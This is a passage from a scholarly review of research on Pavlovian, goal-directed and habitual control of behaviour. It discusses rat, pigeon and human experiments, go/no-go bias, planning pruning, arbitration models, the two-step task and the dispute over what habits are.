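In the 2004 model, willpower is a resource that the deliberative system uses up. Dayan and colleagues do not treat the will as a separate entity. They write that when effortful goal-directed control prevails over Pavlovian responses or habit, one can view the result as "a sort of top-down quashing", which resembles what other theorists call the will.

Defining willpower as planning winning the competition avoids adding another controller to supervise the rest, but it doesn't explain why planning wins. The explanation has to come from the arbitration rule, and the 2006 model has no rule for setting the Pavlovian weight. The 2004 model, in which resistance takes effort, is more specific because it predicts that people will resist more when more is at stake.

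Chandra Sripada, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, argues that only a distinct faculty of will can explain weakness of will. Haas's examples count against this, because two controllers and a rule for choosing between them are enough to produce an action the person judges worse.

### Rats that approached a cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a Pavlovian response that adapted at once. This is evidence against sorting the controllers by intelligence, with a Pavlovian one that only repeats old associations and a goal-directed one that adapts.

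Twelve rats each had a tube into the mouth, so they could not refuse a liquid. A lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then the tube delivered a squirt of salt water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

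The experimenters then injected two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. They did not taste the salt again until later that day, when their tongue and paw movements showed that they now liked it. Several days later, with their salt levels restored, the rats had partly gone back to avoiding the salt lever.

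A cached value cannot explain the rats' first approach to the salt lever. Every experience with that lever had been bad, so its cached value should have stayed negative until they tasted the salt again. The group was small. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for a metal lever to become attractive, but that would not explain why the rats went on ignoring the third lever.

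To describe the change, Robinson and Berridge use a formula from a 2009 model. Leaving out rewards expected later, it is

attraction = r + log κ

where r is the learned value and κ (kappa) reflects the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rats trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so attraction equals the learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 20, attraction becomes about −2 + 3 = 1.

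With these invented numbers, applying the same κ to every cue would raise the third lever's value from 0 to 3, making it more attractive than the salt lever. The change must therefore apply only to salt cues, which requires the rat to have learned which lever comes before salt.

Dayan and Berridge conclude that Pavlovian prediction can be model-based, because it can include what the outcome is as well as how good it has been. Ordinary planning would not have been enough, since the rats could remember only a bad value for intense saltiness. They had to combine a memory of the taste with their current bodily state. Doing so may be much simpler than searching a tree of consequences. One possibility Dayan and Berridge consider is stimulus substitution, in which the lever activates some of the same brain areas as the taste. Salt deficiency could then make the lever attractive in the same way that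 it makes salt attractive.

Instrumental actions seem to adapt less readily. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier tests in which salt-deficient rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. The thirsty rats that had pressed a lever for sodium did press more once they needed salt, but the lever was also a cue for salt, so some of their presses may have been Pavlovian approach. This makes the experiment weaker evidence than it first appears that rats use a map to look up the results of their actions.

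Pavlovian predictions do not always adapt like this. Dayan and Berridge note that devaluing a food immediately affects responses to a cue that came directly before it, but has less effect on responses to a cue learned about only through another cue. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine released at a food cue, without any new pairings of the cue and food, but concluded that both model-based and model-free learning contribute to dopamine signals. Pavlovian control, like instrumental control, can therefore use either stored or newly computed values.

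### A sound that makes a rat press harder

In Pavlovian–instrumental transfer, a cue changes how hard an animal works at an action that was never paired with that cue. Suppose a rat learns that a tone comes before food, with no lever in the chamber. Separately, it learns to press a lever for food, with no tone. The experimenter then plays the tone while the lever is available, usually without giving any food, and the rat presses more. The rat can't have already formed a habit of pressing in response to the tone, because it had never pressed while the tone was on.

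Dayan and Berridge distinguish two forms of transfer. In specific transfer, the tone increases work for the food it predicts. In general transfer, it increases work for something else, usually another food. A cue for an electric shock suppresses pressing for food.

Specific transfer, like the behavior in the salt experiment, depends on which outcome the cue predicts and not just on whether that outcome is good. But it can also be insensitive to the outcome's current value. In a 2004 experiment with extended training, Holland devalued a food and found that its cue still made rats work harder at the response that had earned it.

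The obvious explanation is that the cue had a cached value. Dayan and Berridge suggest another, that with long training the cue comes to predict something like "tasty food" rather than a particular food. Devaluing one food would leave that prediction intact. They compare it to smelling cooking in the street and feeling hungry without knowing what the dish is. They propose testing the two explanations with a wider range of rewards. A cue that predicts food in general should increase work for other foods but not for drugs or sex, whereas a cue with only a cached value should increase work for all of them.

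The smell of the bakery might also, through transfer, make a person walk faster to a café where they already planned to have breakfast. This involves no inner conflict, so a theory based on temptation and restraint explains little about it.

### One route with several parts

Rolls can reply that the animal experiments have only divided up the implicit route. The 2025 paper describes five levels of control: reflexes, learned responses such as approach, habits, goal-directed actions, and reasoning in language. The first four can operate without the fifth. A rat that stops pressing a lever for devalued food is goal-directed, but on this scheme it is still using the implicit route, so the goal-directed controller is not the same as Rolls's explicit route.

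This answer reconciles Rolls's theory with the salt experiment, since salt can be a reward whose value depends on the body's needs. The tray example no longer counts against the theory either, because the second level includes approach. But the answer adopts the distinctions drawn from the experiments. To predict whether someone will reach for a bun, turn in from habit or walk past, one has to know which level is in control, and the label "implicit" does not identify it. The 2004 model is harder to defend, because its affective system is supposed to have different goals from its deliberative one, and neither habits nor Pavlovian responses require this.

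The number of controllers is also uncertain. Counting ways of predicting separately for Pavlovian and instrumental control gives four kinds of learning, and Rolls counts five levels. Zina Ward, also writing for Brains Blog, warns that a theory that divides up the mind depends on those divisions being sound.

The reply's more serious point is that none of the three controllers gives or weighs reasons. A person may refuse the bun because of a promise, defend the refusal to a friend and change their mind when the friend finds a flaw in the argument. The goal-directed controller can calculate that refusing leads to better health, but the theory doesn't explain how an argument could persuade someone to value health more. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a newspaper report about unhygienic street food in London might make its smell less tempting there, but they don't explain how reading the report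 could change what the smell predicts.

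## Pavlovian bias measured in people, 2011–2026

A computer task that pays people to keep still can create the same kind of conflict as making dieters push a tray away to get a bun, and it is less awkward to run. People lose money if they press a key, much as a pigeon loses grain by pecking.

### Pressing and withholding

Most earlier experiments on human learning rewarded people for acting, so the Pavlovian and instrumental controllers would have favored the same response. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) instead combined each response (go or no-go) with each kind of outcome (reward or punishment).

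Forty-seven adults learned by trial and error how to respond to four abstract pictures. On each trial, they saw one picture for a second. Soon afterward a circle appeared on the left or right of the screen, and they could press the key for that side ("go") or do nothing ("no-go"). Two of the pictures offered a chance to win £1, and the other two carried a risk of losing £1. Within each pair, the right response was to press for one picture and to do nothing for the other. The right response led to the better outcome 80 percent of the time, and the wrong one 20 percent. Each person saw each picture 60 times.

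Participants were better at learning to press when pressing won money than when it prevented a loss, and better at learning to withhold when withholding prevented a loss than when it won money. Saeedpour, Hossein and colleagues (2023) report in *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* that accuracy was nearly perfect for pressing to win, lower but still above chance for pressing or withholding to avoid a loss, and close to chance on average for withholding to win. Withholding to win is almost an omission schedule, since a press cuts the chance of winning from 80 to 20 percent.

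Guitart-Masip and colleagues counted people as learners if, in every condition, they got at least 60 percent of all trials right and at least 80 percent in the second half. Only 26 of the 47 people met this criterion. The other 21 could have fallen short in any condition, so at most 21 never learned to withhold a response to get a reward. Two people almost never withheld a response in that condition, although they were right on more than 80 percent of trials in each of the others.

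In a 2011 version of the task, the experimenters told people the right responses and trained them heavily. The threat of a loss still interfered with pressing, but the prospect of a reward no longer interfered with withholding a press. Knowing what to do may therefore protect people better against the Pavlovian influence of reward than against that of threatened loss.

### A Pavlovian term

To explain the pattern, Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted a model in which a person compares two quantities:

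press: Q(go) + b + πV

withhold: Q(no-go)

The Q values are ordinary learned values of the two responses to a picture. The constant b is a general preference for pressing, which people showed from the start. V is the average outcome that has followed the picture, whatever the person did, and π sets how strongly V affects pressing. V is positive for pictures that can lead to a win and negative for those that can lead to a loss, so it encourages pressing for the first kind and discourages it for the second. As in the 2006 model, the strength of the Pavlovian influence is fixed for each person.

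Suppose that £1 counts as 4 units, b is 0.8 and π is 0.7, all invented numbers. Once learning is complete, the right response is worth 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4 more than the wrong one. For the picture that rewards withholding, V settles at about 2.1, so the Pavlovian term adds about 1.5 to pressing and b adds another 0.8. Together they almost cancel the advantage of withholding. Leaving out random lapses, which the full model includes, the accuracies are:

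| Condition | Accuracy without the Pavlovian term (π = 0) | Accuracy with it (π = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 96% | Over 99% |
| Press to avoid a loss | 96% | 93% |
| Withhold to avoid a loss | 83% | 91% |
| Withhold to win | 83% | 54% |

A general preference for pressing makes both withholding conditions harder, but only the Pavlovian term makes one harder than the other. Success at withholding also strengthens the urge to press, as in the 2006 pigeon simulations.

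The model with the Pavlovian term fitted people's choices better than five simpler or alternative models. One of those five had no Pavlovian term but let people react more strongly to losses than to wins, or the reverse. It fitted worse, so a difference in sensitivity to wins and losses does not explain the results.

The effect may depend on a signal before the response. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* (2016) reports that reward and punishment affected going and stopping in much the same way, but its experiment had no separate cue at the start of each trial to tell people what was at stake. The result is evidence against a simple link between reward and action, but weaker evidence against a Pavlovian controller, because such a controller responds to signals.

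### Plans cut short

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) looked for a Pavlovian response in how people plan, rather than in how they move. Their 46 participants first learned the routes between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. Some moves won 140 or 20 pence, others lost 20 pence, and a few had a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. Given a starting box and a number of moves between two and eight, people had to find the sequence that earned the most.

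Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to work through. In the model that Huys and colleagues fitted, a person looking ahead may stop at any move and treat everything beyond it as worth nothing. On average, this gives

value of a move = its own gain or loss + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

where γ is the chance of stopping. The model has one γ for moves with a large loss and another for all other moves. Stopping after a large loss is called pruning, because it cuts off a branch of the decision tree.

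Suppose one plan loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70, while another gains 20 and then loses 20, for a total of 0. If γ is 0.6 after a large loss and 0.2 otherwise, the person values the first plan at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and the second at 20 − 0.8 × 20 = 4, and so chooses the worse plan.

In 40 of the 46 people, the fitted chance of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than after other moves. This pruning did no harm in the group with the 140-pence loss, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. It reduced earnings in the other two groups, most of all when the loss was 70 pence. If people had pruned to save effort at little cost, these two groups should have pruned less, but the chance of stopping did not differ reliably between groups. Huys and colleagues therefore regard pruning as a Pavlovian response, in which a large loss inhibits further thought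 regardless of the cost.

A simple dislike of losses does not explain the result. People treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but even with this weighting, the model had to include pruning to fit their choices. People also accepted a large loss when the plan was short enough for them to see the gain that followed.

The weaker part of the argument is the inference that pruning is Pavlovian because it does not adapt. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the analysis covered 24 problems per person, which may have been too few for people to learn that pruning reduced their earnings. In one of Kool and colleagues' experiments, people also kept planning when it no longer earned them more, and that would not usually be called a Pavlovian response.

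A second result looks more like the animal experiments. One box often led to the 140-pence gain on the next move. When people had only one move left, moving to that box lost them 20 pence, while the alternative gained them 20. They still chose the box on about 40 percent of these trials, as if it had become attractive in itself.

If the interpretation of pruning is right, the Pavlovian controller affects which consequences the goal-directed controller takes into account, as well as competing with the finished plan. A person could therefore follow the best plan they had considered and still be under Pavlovian influence.

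### Choosing the better predictor

A fixed weight can describe the strength of a person's Pavlovian bias but can't explain why the bias would be stronger in some situations than in others. In *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Dorfman and Gershman (2019) propose that the brain keeps two predictors of reward and favors whichever has predicted better. The Pavlovian predictor learns θ(s), the chance of reward after signal s, and the instrumental predictor learns θ(s, a), the chance of reward after signal s and action a.

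The instrumental predictor can represent anything the Pavlovian one can, and more. But it has to divide the same experience between several actions, so runs of luck mislead it more easily. The simpler Pavlovian predictor is therefore better when actions don't affect the outcome, but when they do, the instrumental predictor soon makes up for its slower start.

The comparison uses Bayes' rule. L is the logarithm of the odds that outcomes are uncontrollable, and it changes after each trial:

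after a reward: L ← L + log(θ(s) / θ(s, a))

after no reward: L ← L + log((1 − θ(s)) / (1 − θ(s, a)))

The Pavlovian weight is then w = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), and the values of the two responses are

press: (1 − w) × θ(s, press) + w × θ(s)

withhold: (1 − w) × θ(s, withhold)

Suppose withholding brings a reward 75 percent of the time. The instrumental predictor's estimate matches that rate, while the Pavlovian predictor's estimate is 50 percent. When a person withholds, each reward lowers L by 0.41 and each missing reward raises it by 0.69. L falls by an average of 0.13 per trial, so control shifts to the instrumental side. Now suppose rewards come half the time whatever the person does, but a lucky run has left the instrumental estimate for pressing at 70 percent. Each press then raises L by an average of 0.09, and the Pavlovian weight grows.

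Dorfman and Gershman tested the idea online with three colored squares and no punishments. Pressing the space bar at one square earned a small bonus 75 percent of the time, and not pressing at another earned it equally often. Only the third square, the decoy, differed between conditions. In the high-control condition, pressing at the decoy earned the bonus 80 percent of the time. In the low-control condition, the decoy gave the bonus half the time, whether or not the participant pressed.

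The measure of bias was accuracy at the first square minus accuracy at the second. The bias was larger in the low-control condition, both when different people did the two conditions (185 people) and when the same people did both (129 people). The decoy therefore changed how people responded to squares whose rules stayed the same throughout. A model that updated the Pavlovian weight on every trial explained the choices better than one with a fixed weight. The bias also shrank with practice, as the theory predicts.

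The effects were small, about 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second, and each only just reached statistical significance. Dorfman and Gershman also excluded about 30 percent of participants for making too many errors. They excluded anyone who pressed on more than 70 percent of trials with the square that rewarded not pressing, so the main analysis left out the people with the strongest bias.

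The theory explains pigeons' behavior less well. Under an omission schedule, the bird has almost complete control over whether it eats, so the Pavlovian weight should fall toward zero and the pecking should stop. This prediction fits Sanabria and colleagues' birds, but not the birds in Williams and Williams's study that kept pecking. Dorfman and Gershman list negative automaintenance among the findings their model does not yet explain. Animals may adjust the weight only within limits, or pigeons may adjust it less than people do.

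### Signals in the brain

If the brain updates a Pavlovian weight, some measure of brain activity should change with it. In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021) looked for such measures in data from two earlier experiments that included losses as well as wins. One was the 2012 scanner experiment, and the other recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 34 people.

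The model with a changing weight again fitted best, though less decisively than in 2019. Theta activity (4 to 8 cycles per second) over the midfrontal cortex was weaker when the model's Pavlovian weight was high. Earlier work had linked this rhythm to suppressing Pavlovian responses, so the result suggests that people exert less control when they believe control is useless. In the scanner data, the inferior frontal gyrus, which helps stop actions, responded more to pictures that called for withholding than for pressing, but only when the Pavlovian weight was high. This makes sense if withholding takes extra effort at those times.

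Activity in a third region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rose with the Pavlovian weight, although most earlier studies had found more activity there when people had more control. Gershman and colleagues call this result surprising.

Theta activity is also an uncertain measure of control. *Striatal BOLD and midfrontal theta power express motivation for action* (2021) reports that theta power differed between pressing and withholding, peaked around the time of the response, and rose and fell with activity in the striatum. Some of what looks like suppression of an urge may therefore be part of preparing to act. However, Gershman and colleagues measured theta at a different time, in the first third of a second after the picture appeared.

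Stimulating the brain gives more direct evidence than recording from it. *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2023) found that stimulating this part of the frontal cortex changed the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental control when people faced electric shocks as punishment.

### Fear as a safeguard

So far the Pavlovian bias has mostly cost people money. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, argue that it also helps protect an animal from injury while it is still learning what is dangerous. A learner that adds rewards and punishments into one total will accept early pain for later gains. A separate fear system tracks pain on its own, so later rewards can't cancel it out.

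In their model, a Pavlovian system learns how much pain to expect in each place, V_p, and adds it to the appeal of withdrawing:

withdraw: (1 − ω) × Q + ω × V_p

other actions: (1 − ω) × Q

The weight ω is proportional to the average size of recent prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1. Fear therefore has the most influence when outcomes are surprising, as in a new place, and less once the animal knows what to expect.

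Mahajan and colleagues simulated an animal looking for a goal in a grid with painful squares. With the weight ω fixed at 0.5, the animal suffered less pain than with no fear but took more steps to learn. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it avoided pain so strongly that it kept wandering without finding the goal. With a changing ω, it was almost as safe as at 0.5 and learned faster. The comparison somewhat favors the changing weight, since the researchers tuned its settings for each grid. They claim only that some settings improve the balance between safety and speed.

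They then gave 28 people a virtual-reality task with jellyfish of four colors. On each of 240 trials, a person either touched the jellyfish or drew back, and the wrong choice usually led to a painful electric shock. During the first half of the experiment, jellyfish of two of the colors gave shocks half the time whatever the person did. Shocks from these jellyfish depended on the response only later.

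Direct measures of the bias in choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect. The support comes from model comparison, in which a changing ω explained both choices and reaction times better than a fixed one. But uncertainty only ever decreased during the experiment, so a bias that fades with practice might explain the results equally well. Mahajan and colleagues propose a version of the experiment in which some outcomes become less certain, which would distinguish between these explanations.

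They also acknowledge that an instrumental system with a stronger reaction to punishment might behave in the same way. The simulations therefore show that a Pavlovian fear system can be useful, but not that safe learning requires one. In *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) place such biases among methods that make learning safer by changing how a learner explores rather than its goal. These methods require little computation, but they keep the learner in predictable places, so it may miss better rewards elsewhere.

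The safety theory and Dorfman and Gershman's controllability theory make the same predictions in most situations, because outcomes that people cannot control are often also hard to predict. Their predictions differ when a signal always leads to a shock, whatever the person does. Under the safety theory, fear should lose its influence over behavior because the shock is perfectly predictable, while under the controllability theory, the Pavlovian weight should stay high because the shock is uncontrollable.

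### Measuring the same person twice

Researchers have used the go/no-go task to compare people with and without anxiety, depression, trauma and other conditions. These comparisons assume that the size of a person's bias is fairly stable over time, but early tests gave little support for this. One project that retested people after 6 to 18 months found a correlation of only 0.10 for the Pavlovian term. Saeedpour and colleagues reproduced the original pattern online and retested 114 people after two weeks. The correlation was 0.40 for a simple measure of the bias and 0.25 for the model's estimate, both well below the 0.7 that psychologists usually want.

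In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues turned the task into a game about repairing robots, which 103 people played up to four times in a month. Average accuracy rose from 85 percent on the first day to nearly perfect afterward, and the Pavlovian bias fell by half or more. Some players had apparently worked out that each kind of outcome came with one robot that needed a press and one that did not, so once they knew the answer for one, they could deduce the other.

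A second version prevented this by using 24 robots, each for only 8 to 12 trials, in groups that did not always include every type. Among 110 new players, the bias was larger and faded less, and correlations between sessions ranged from about 0.70 to 0.99 across the model's parameters. The task had therefore caused part of the earlier unreliability. But these correlations are not directly comparable with the simple correlations from earlier studies, because they come from a statistical model that also corrects for measurement error, and the longest interval between sessions in the second version was two weeks.

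### Inborn or learned

Unlike a pigeon's peck, a person's key press is not obviously an inborn behavior. In everyday life, people usually have to act to get a reward, and they often avoid trouble by doing nothing. Adults may have learned this long before they enter a laboratory. The bias would then be a learned expectation about actions, and explaining it would not require a Pavlovian controller.

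The initial preference for pressing looks like such an expectation. In the 2012 data, people leaned toward pressing during the first 40 trials even when a loss was at stake, but by the last 40 trials they leaned toward not pressing in those conditions. A belief that acting is generally rewarded would explain the early preference but not the reversal, which a Pavlovian influence should produce as people learn which pictures threaten a loss. Gershman and colleagues explain both by assuming that people start out expecting something good from every picture.

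Learning during the task also contributes to the bias. As Dorfman and Gershman acknowledge, Swart and colleagues found in 2017 that people learned faster from both rewards and punishments after pressing than after withholding. People who learn this way would come to press too much for rewards and too little to avoid losses, even without any Pavlovian urge at the moment of choice.

*Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases* (2018) describes how a task with more than one key can separate a Pavlovian urge to act from lopsided learning. The urge should make people press more in general, including on the wrong key, whereas lopsided learning should make them favor the particular key whose press was rewarded. Data from 34 people supported both biases, and frontal theta activity was associated with a weaker urge to respond. In a 2026 experiment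 on obsessive-compulsive disorder, *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, people later preferred pictures that had required a press to those that had not, and the money they had won or lost did not fully explain this preference. This also suggests that acting affects what people learn about value.

Dorfman and Gershman's decoy gives the best evidence that the Pavlovian bias is not simply a habit of pressing. Pressing was rewarded more often in the high-control condition, so a learned preference for it should have been stronger there, but the bias was weaker. However, the experiment used only rewards, and Dorfman and Gershman note that a version with punishments would be a stronger test.

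The bias faded with practice, but it faded less in the version of the robot game that players could not solve by elimination. Much of the original decline may therefore have come from reasoning about the game rather than unlearning an expectation. Such reasoning would have overridden an inborn urge as easily as a learned one, so the decline is weak evidence that the bias is learned.

There is good evidence that expecting reward or punishment changes people's readiness to act, even when the consequences of acting don't justify the change. It is much less certain that this bias is inborn. The force-fed chicks that pecked at a lit key had never learned that pecking brings food, but adults in these experiments have had years of rewards for acting. Researchers could try to reverse that history by training people for weeks on games in which keeping still wins money and pressing a key prevents losses,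 then testing them with new pictures. A learned bias should weaken or reverse after this training, while an inborn one should reappear as soon as people learn which pictures predict a reward.

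## What a habit is: the dispute since 2011

People's readiness to press a key for money could be a habit they bring to the laboratory. This is hard to test because psychologists have rarely produced a new habit in people, and they disagree about what the habitual controller learns. In the 2005 model, the habitual controller learns cached values, which makes habit a form of model-free learning. From 2011, a short computer task seemed to measure both model-free and model-based learning in the same person.

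### A reward reached by the rarer route

In the two-step task, a first choice leads to a second by either a common route (70 percent of the time) or a rare one (30 percent). In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people do 201 trials each. The first choice was between two Tibetan characters, each usually leading to its own colored screen. The second was between two options on the screen that appeared, each with some chance of paying money. These chances changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

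Suppose character A leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a green one 30% of the time, and character B does the reverse. Both characters and both screens start with a value of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. A person chooses A, gets the green screen and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.6 and chooses A again. A model-based learner raises the value of green to 0.6, then calculates that A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so it switches to B.

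People showed both patterns. Reward made 14 of the 17 people more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected of a model-free learner. In 10 people the effect of reward depended on the route, as expected of a planner, and 7 of these 10 also showed the model-free pattern. In the best-fitting model, the median weight was 61 percent on model-free values and 39 percent on model-based ones.

Two other results received less attention at first. Prediction errors in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Daw and colleagues had expected these signals to be purely model-free, and they took the result as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner. People also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not it had been rewarded and whichever route it had taken,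 which neither kind of learning explains.

### Planning with the wrong map

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, suggested that apparently model-free choices might come from people who were planning but had misunderstood the task. According to a later essay with almost the same title, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the idea came from a failed experiment on habits. Reward had affected people's choices in a way that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain, and the researchers concluded that the instructions had confused the participants.

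They therefore replaced the abstract instructions with a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship, which gave a physical reason for the rarer moves but left the probabilities unchanged. Among the 45 people who played one version or the other, the median weight on planning was 0.76 for the carpet and 0.79 for the spaceship, compared with 0.39 in the 2011 experiment and 0.27 in a repetition with 206 people.

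Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated learners that only planned but misunderstood the task. One kind learned a lot after a common move (learning rate 0.8) and little after a rare one (0.2), as a person might if they dismissed rare moves as flukes. Suppose again that everything is worth 0.5. If choosing A leads to a reward by the common route, blue rises to 0.9 and A is worth 0.16 more than B. If the reward comes by the rare route, green rises to 0.6 and A is worth 0.04 less than B. The two effects would cancel if the learning rates were equal, but because they differ, the learner tends overall to repeat rewarded choices, which the standard analysis counts as model-free.

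The simulations show that misunderstanding the task can produce behavior that looks like model-free learning, but they don't show how much of people's behavior it explains. The story may also have made planning easier or more interesting, besides correcting mistakes. Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment with more people. The story again increased planning, but an effect of reward remained, and excluding people who failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference. The effect was larger when each option always appeared in the same place, so that people could link it to one movement. Luna and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect reflects learned links between stimuli and responses.

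Two monkeys that each made about 15,000 decisions in a similar task continued to show both kinds of influence. They could not have misread instructions, though they could still have learned the structure of the task incorrectly.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare showed that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free learner look like a planner. The scores therefore depend on assumptions about how the person understands the task and how the task is built.

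Even a correct measure of model-free learning might not measure habit. If it did, the measure should rise with practice, but *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training on the task barely altered that balance.

### Five failures and a faster test

Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people's actions habitual. In that experiment, from 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks and then let them eat one until they were full. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

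*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to produce such an effect. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist on the same side. Some had two training trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine and told the students that this wrist was safe. A student with a habit should still have pressed the pedal for that wrist. The second attempt replaced the shocks with a loud noise, the third used rewards, and the last two repeated the 2009 experiment.

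Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments. Chance results from small samples are an unlikely explanation, because the groups were larger than the original groups of 15 and 16 people. But 33 trials is little training compared with the hundreds of rewarded presses a rat makes, and a person who has just heard that a wrist is safe has an unusually clear reason to stop responding.

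In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that another common test also failed to reveal habits. They used a rule under which responding prevented the reward, much as in an omission schedule.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success inducing habits with a phone game that people played in daily life. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, but those who engaged most, and so had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behavior rather than with habit, the reverse of what the 2005 model implies.

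A 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues suggests that people do form habits but usually override them before responding. Participants practiced pressing particular keys for particular symbols for four days, and then the pairing changed. They learned the new pairing easily, but often pressed the old key when the experimenters forced them to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds of seeing the symbol. Further practice made the old response ready sooner, and so more likely to be made by mistake. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that the symbol prepares the habitual response without necessarily triggering it, which leaves time for a goal-directed response to replace it.

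This could explain why the slower tests found so little. The phenomenon is not quite the same, though, because the experiment changed which key was correct rather than what the reward was worth. A forced-response test after devaluation would connect the two lines of work.

In rats, the overtraining effect is better established but still unreliable. Even after long training, pressing often stays goal-directed when the rat has two levers within reach or when food comes at fixed intervals. *Hierarchical Action Control* adds that long-trained rats keep pressing after the food is devalued only while no food arrives. If pressing produces the devalued food, they stop about as fast as less trained rats. Damage to the brain circuit for goal-directed action makes them slower to stop, so a healthy rat, like a person with enough time, seems able to override its habit.

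Speed also complicates arbitration. If a habitual response is ready first, the animal may complete it before planning has begun, so the brain doesn't need to compare the two controllers' uncertainties. *Hierarchical Action Control* uses this idea to interpret why rats become goal-directed again when researchers inactivate the dorsolateral striatum. On this reading, removing the habit simply gives planning more time.

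### Habit as repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits do not involve values at all. In their model, the habitual controller stores a strength H for each action in each situation. After every choice, it moves the strength of the action taken toward 1 and all the others toward 0:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1 − H(s, a)), for the action taken

H(s, b) ← H(s, b) + α(0 − H(s, b)), for every other action

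Reward does not appear in the rule and matters only indirectly, because a goal-directed controller keeps choosing the action that produces reward, and the repetition builds the habit. With α = 0.1, twenty presses in a row raise the strength of pressing from 0 to 0.88. The strength holds no information about the food, so devaluing the food can't change it.

Cached values also explain insensitivity to devaluation, but the two accounts predict different effects of unrewarded presses. Suppose the cached value of a press is also 0.88 and its learning rate is also 0.1. One press without food lowers the cached value to 0.79 but raises the habit strength to 0.89. Under an omission schedule, a habit of this kind therefore fades only if another controller gets the animal to do something else often enough. Habit strength could also explain the overlooked 2011 result that people tended to repeat their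 first choice whatever its outcome.

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) found signs of such a process in seven sets of data from 594 people. In most of these experiments, participants learned which of three keys was right for each of several pictures, and were told after each press whether they were right. With two or three pictures, people could remember the answers, but with six they could not hold all of them in memory, so a slower kind of learning had more influence.

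If the slower learning stored values, each wrong press should have made that key less attractive for that picture, so Collins looked at people's mistakes. With few pictures, people who made a mistake tended to choose the wrong key they had tried less often. With six pictures, this tendency mostly disappeared, and in two data sets people's later mistakes were more often repeats of old ones.

The best-fitting model combined a fast, limited memory with a slow process that treated wrong answers exactly like right ones. On its own, the slow process would never do better than chance. But because the memory produces mostly right answers, the slow process mostly repeats right answers, and the result looks much like learning from reward.

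Collins calls the slow process "habit-like", which seems appropriately cautious, because the process operated within short blocks of learning and nobody tested whether the responses would survive devaluation. The finding bears less directly on habits than on the cached values that researchers had used to explain how people learn in such tasks.

### More than two kinds of learning

Collins and Cockburn had argued in 2020 that the division into model-based and model-free learning distorts research. They wrote that the terms describe two families of algorithms, and that researchers have been too confident in treating each as a process in the brain. Researchers then count a choice that does not look planned as model-free, although it may come from working memory, recall of a single occasion or plain repetition. The 2025 results are an example, because researchers using a standard model would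 have attributed both the memory and the repetition to cached values.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also question the usual assumption that, in people, a few slowly updated values both summarize past rewards and determine the next choice. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, they replaced parts of a standard learning model with neural networks to find out which of its assumptions are needed to explain the data.

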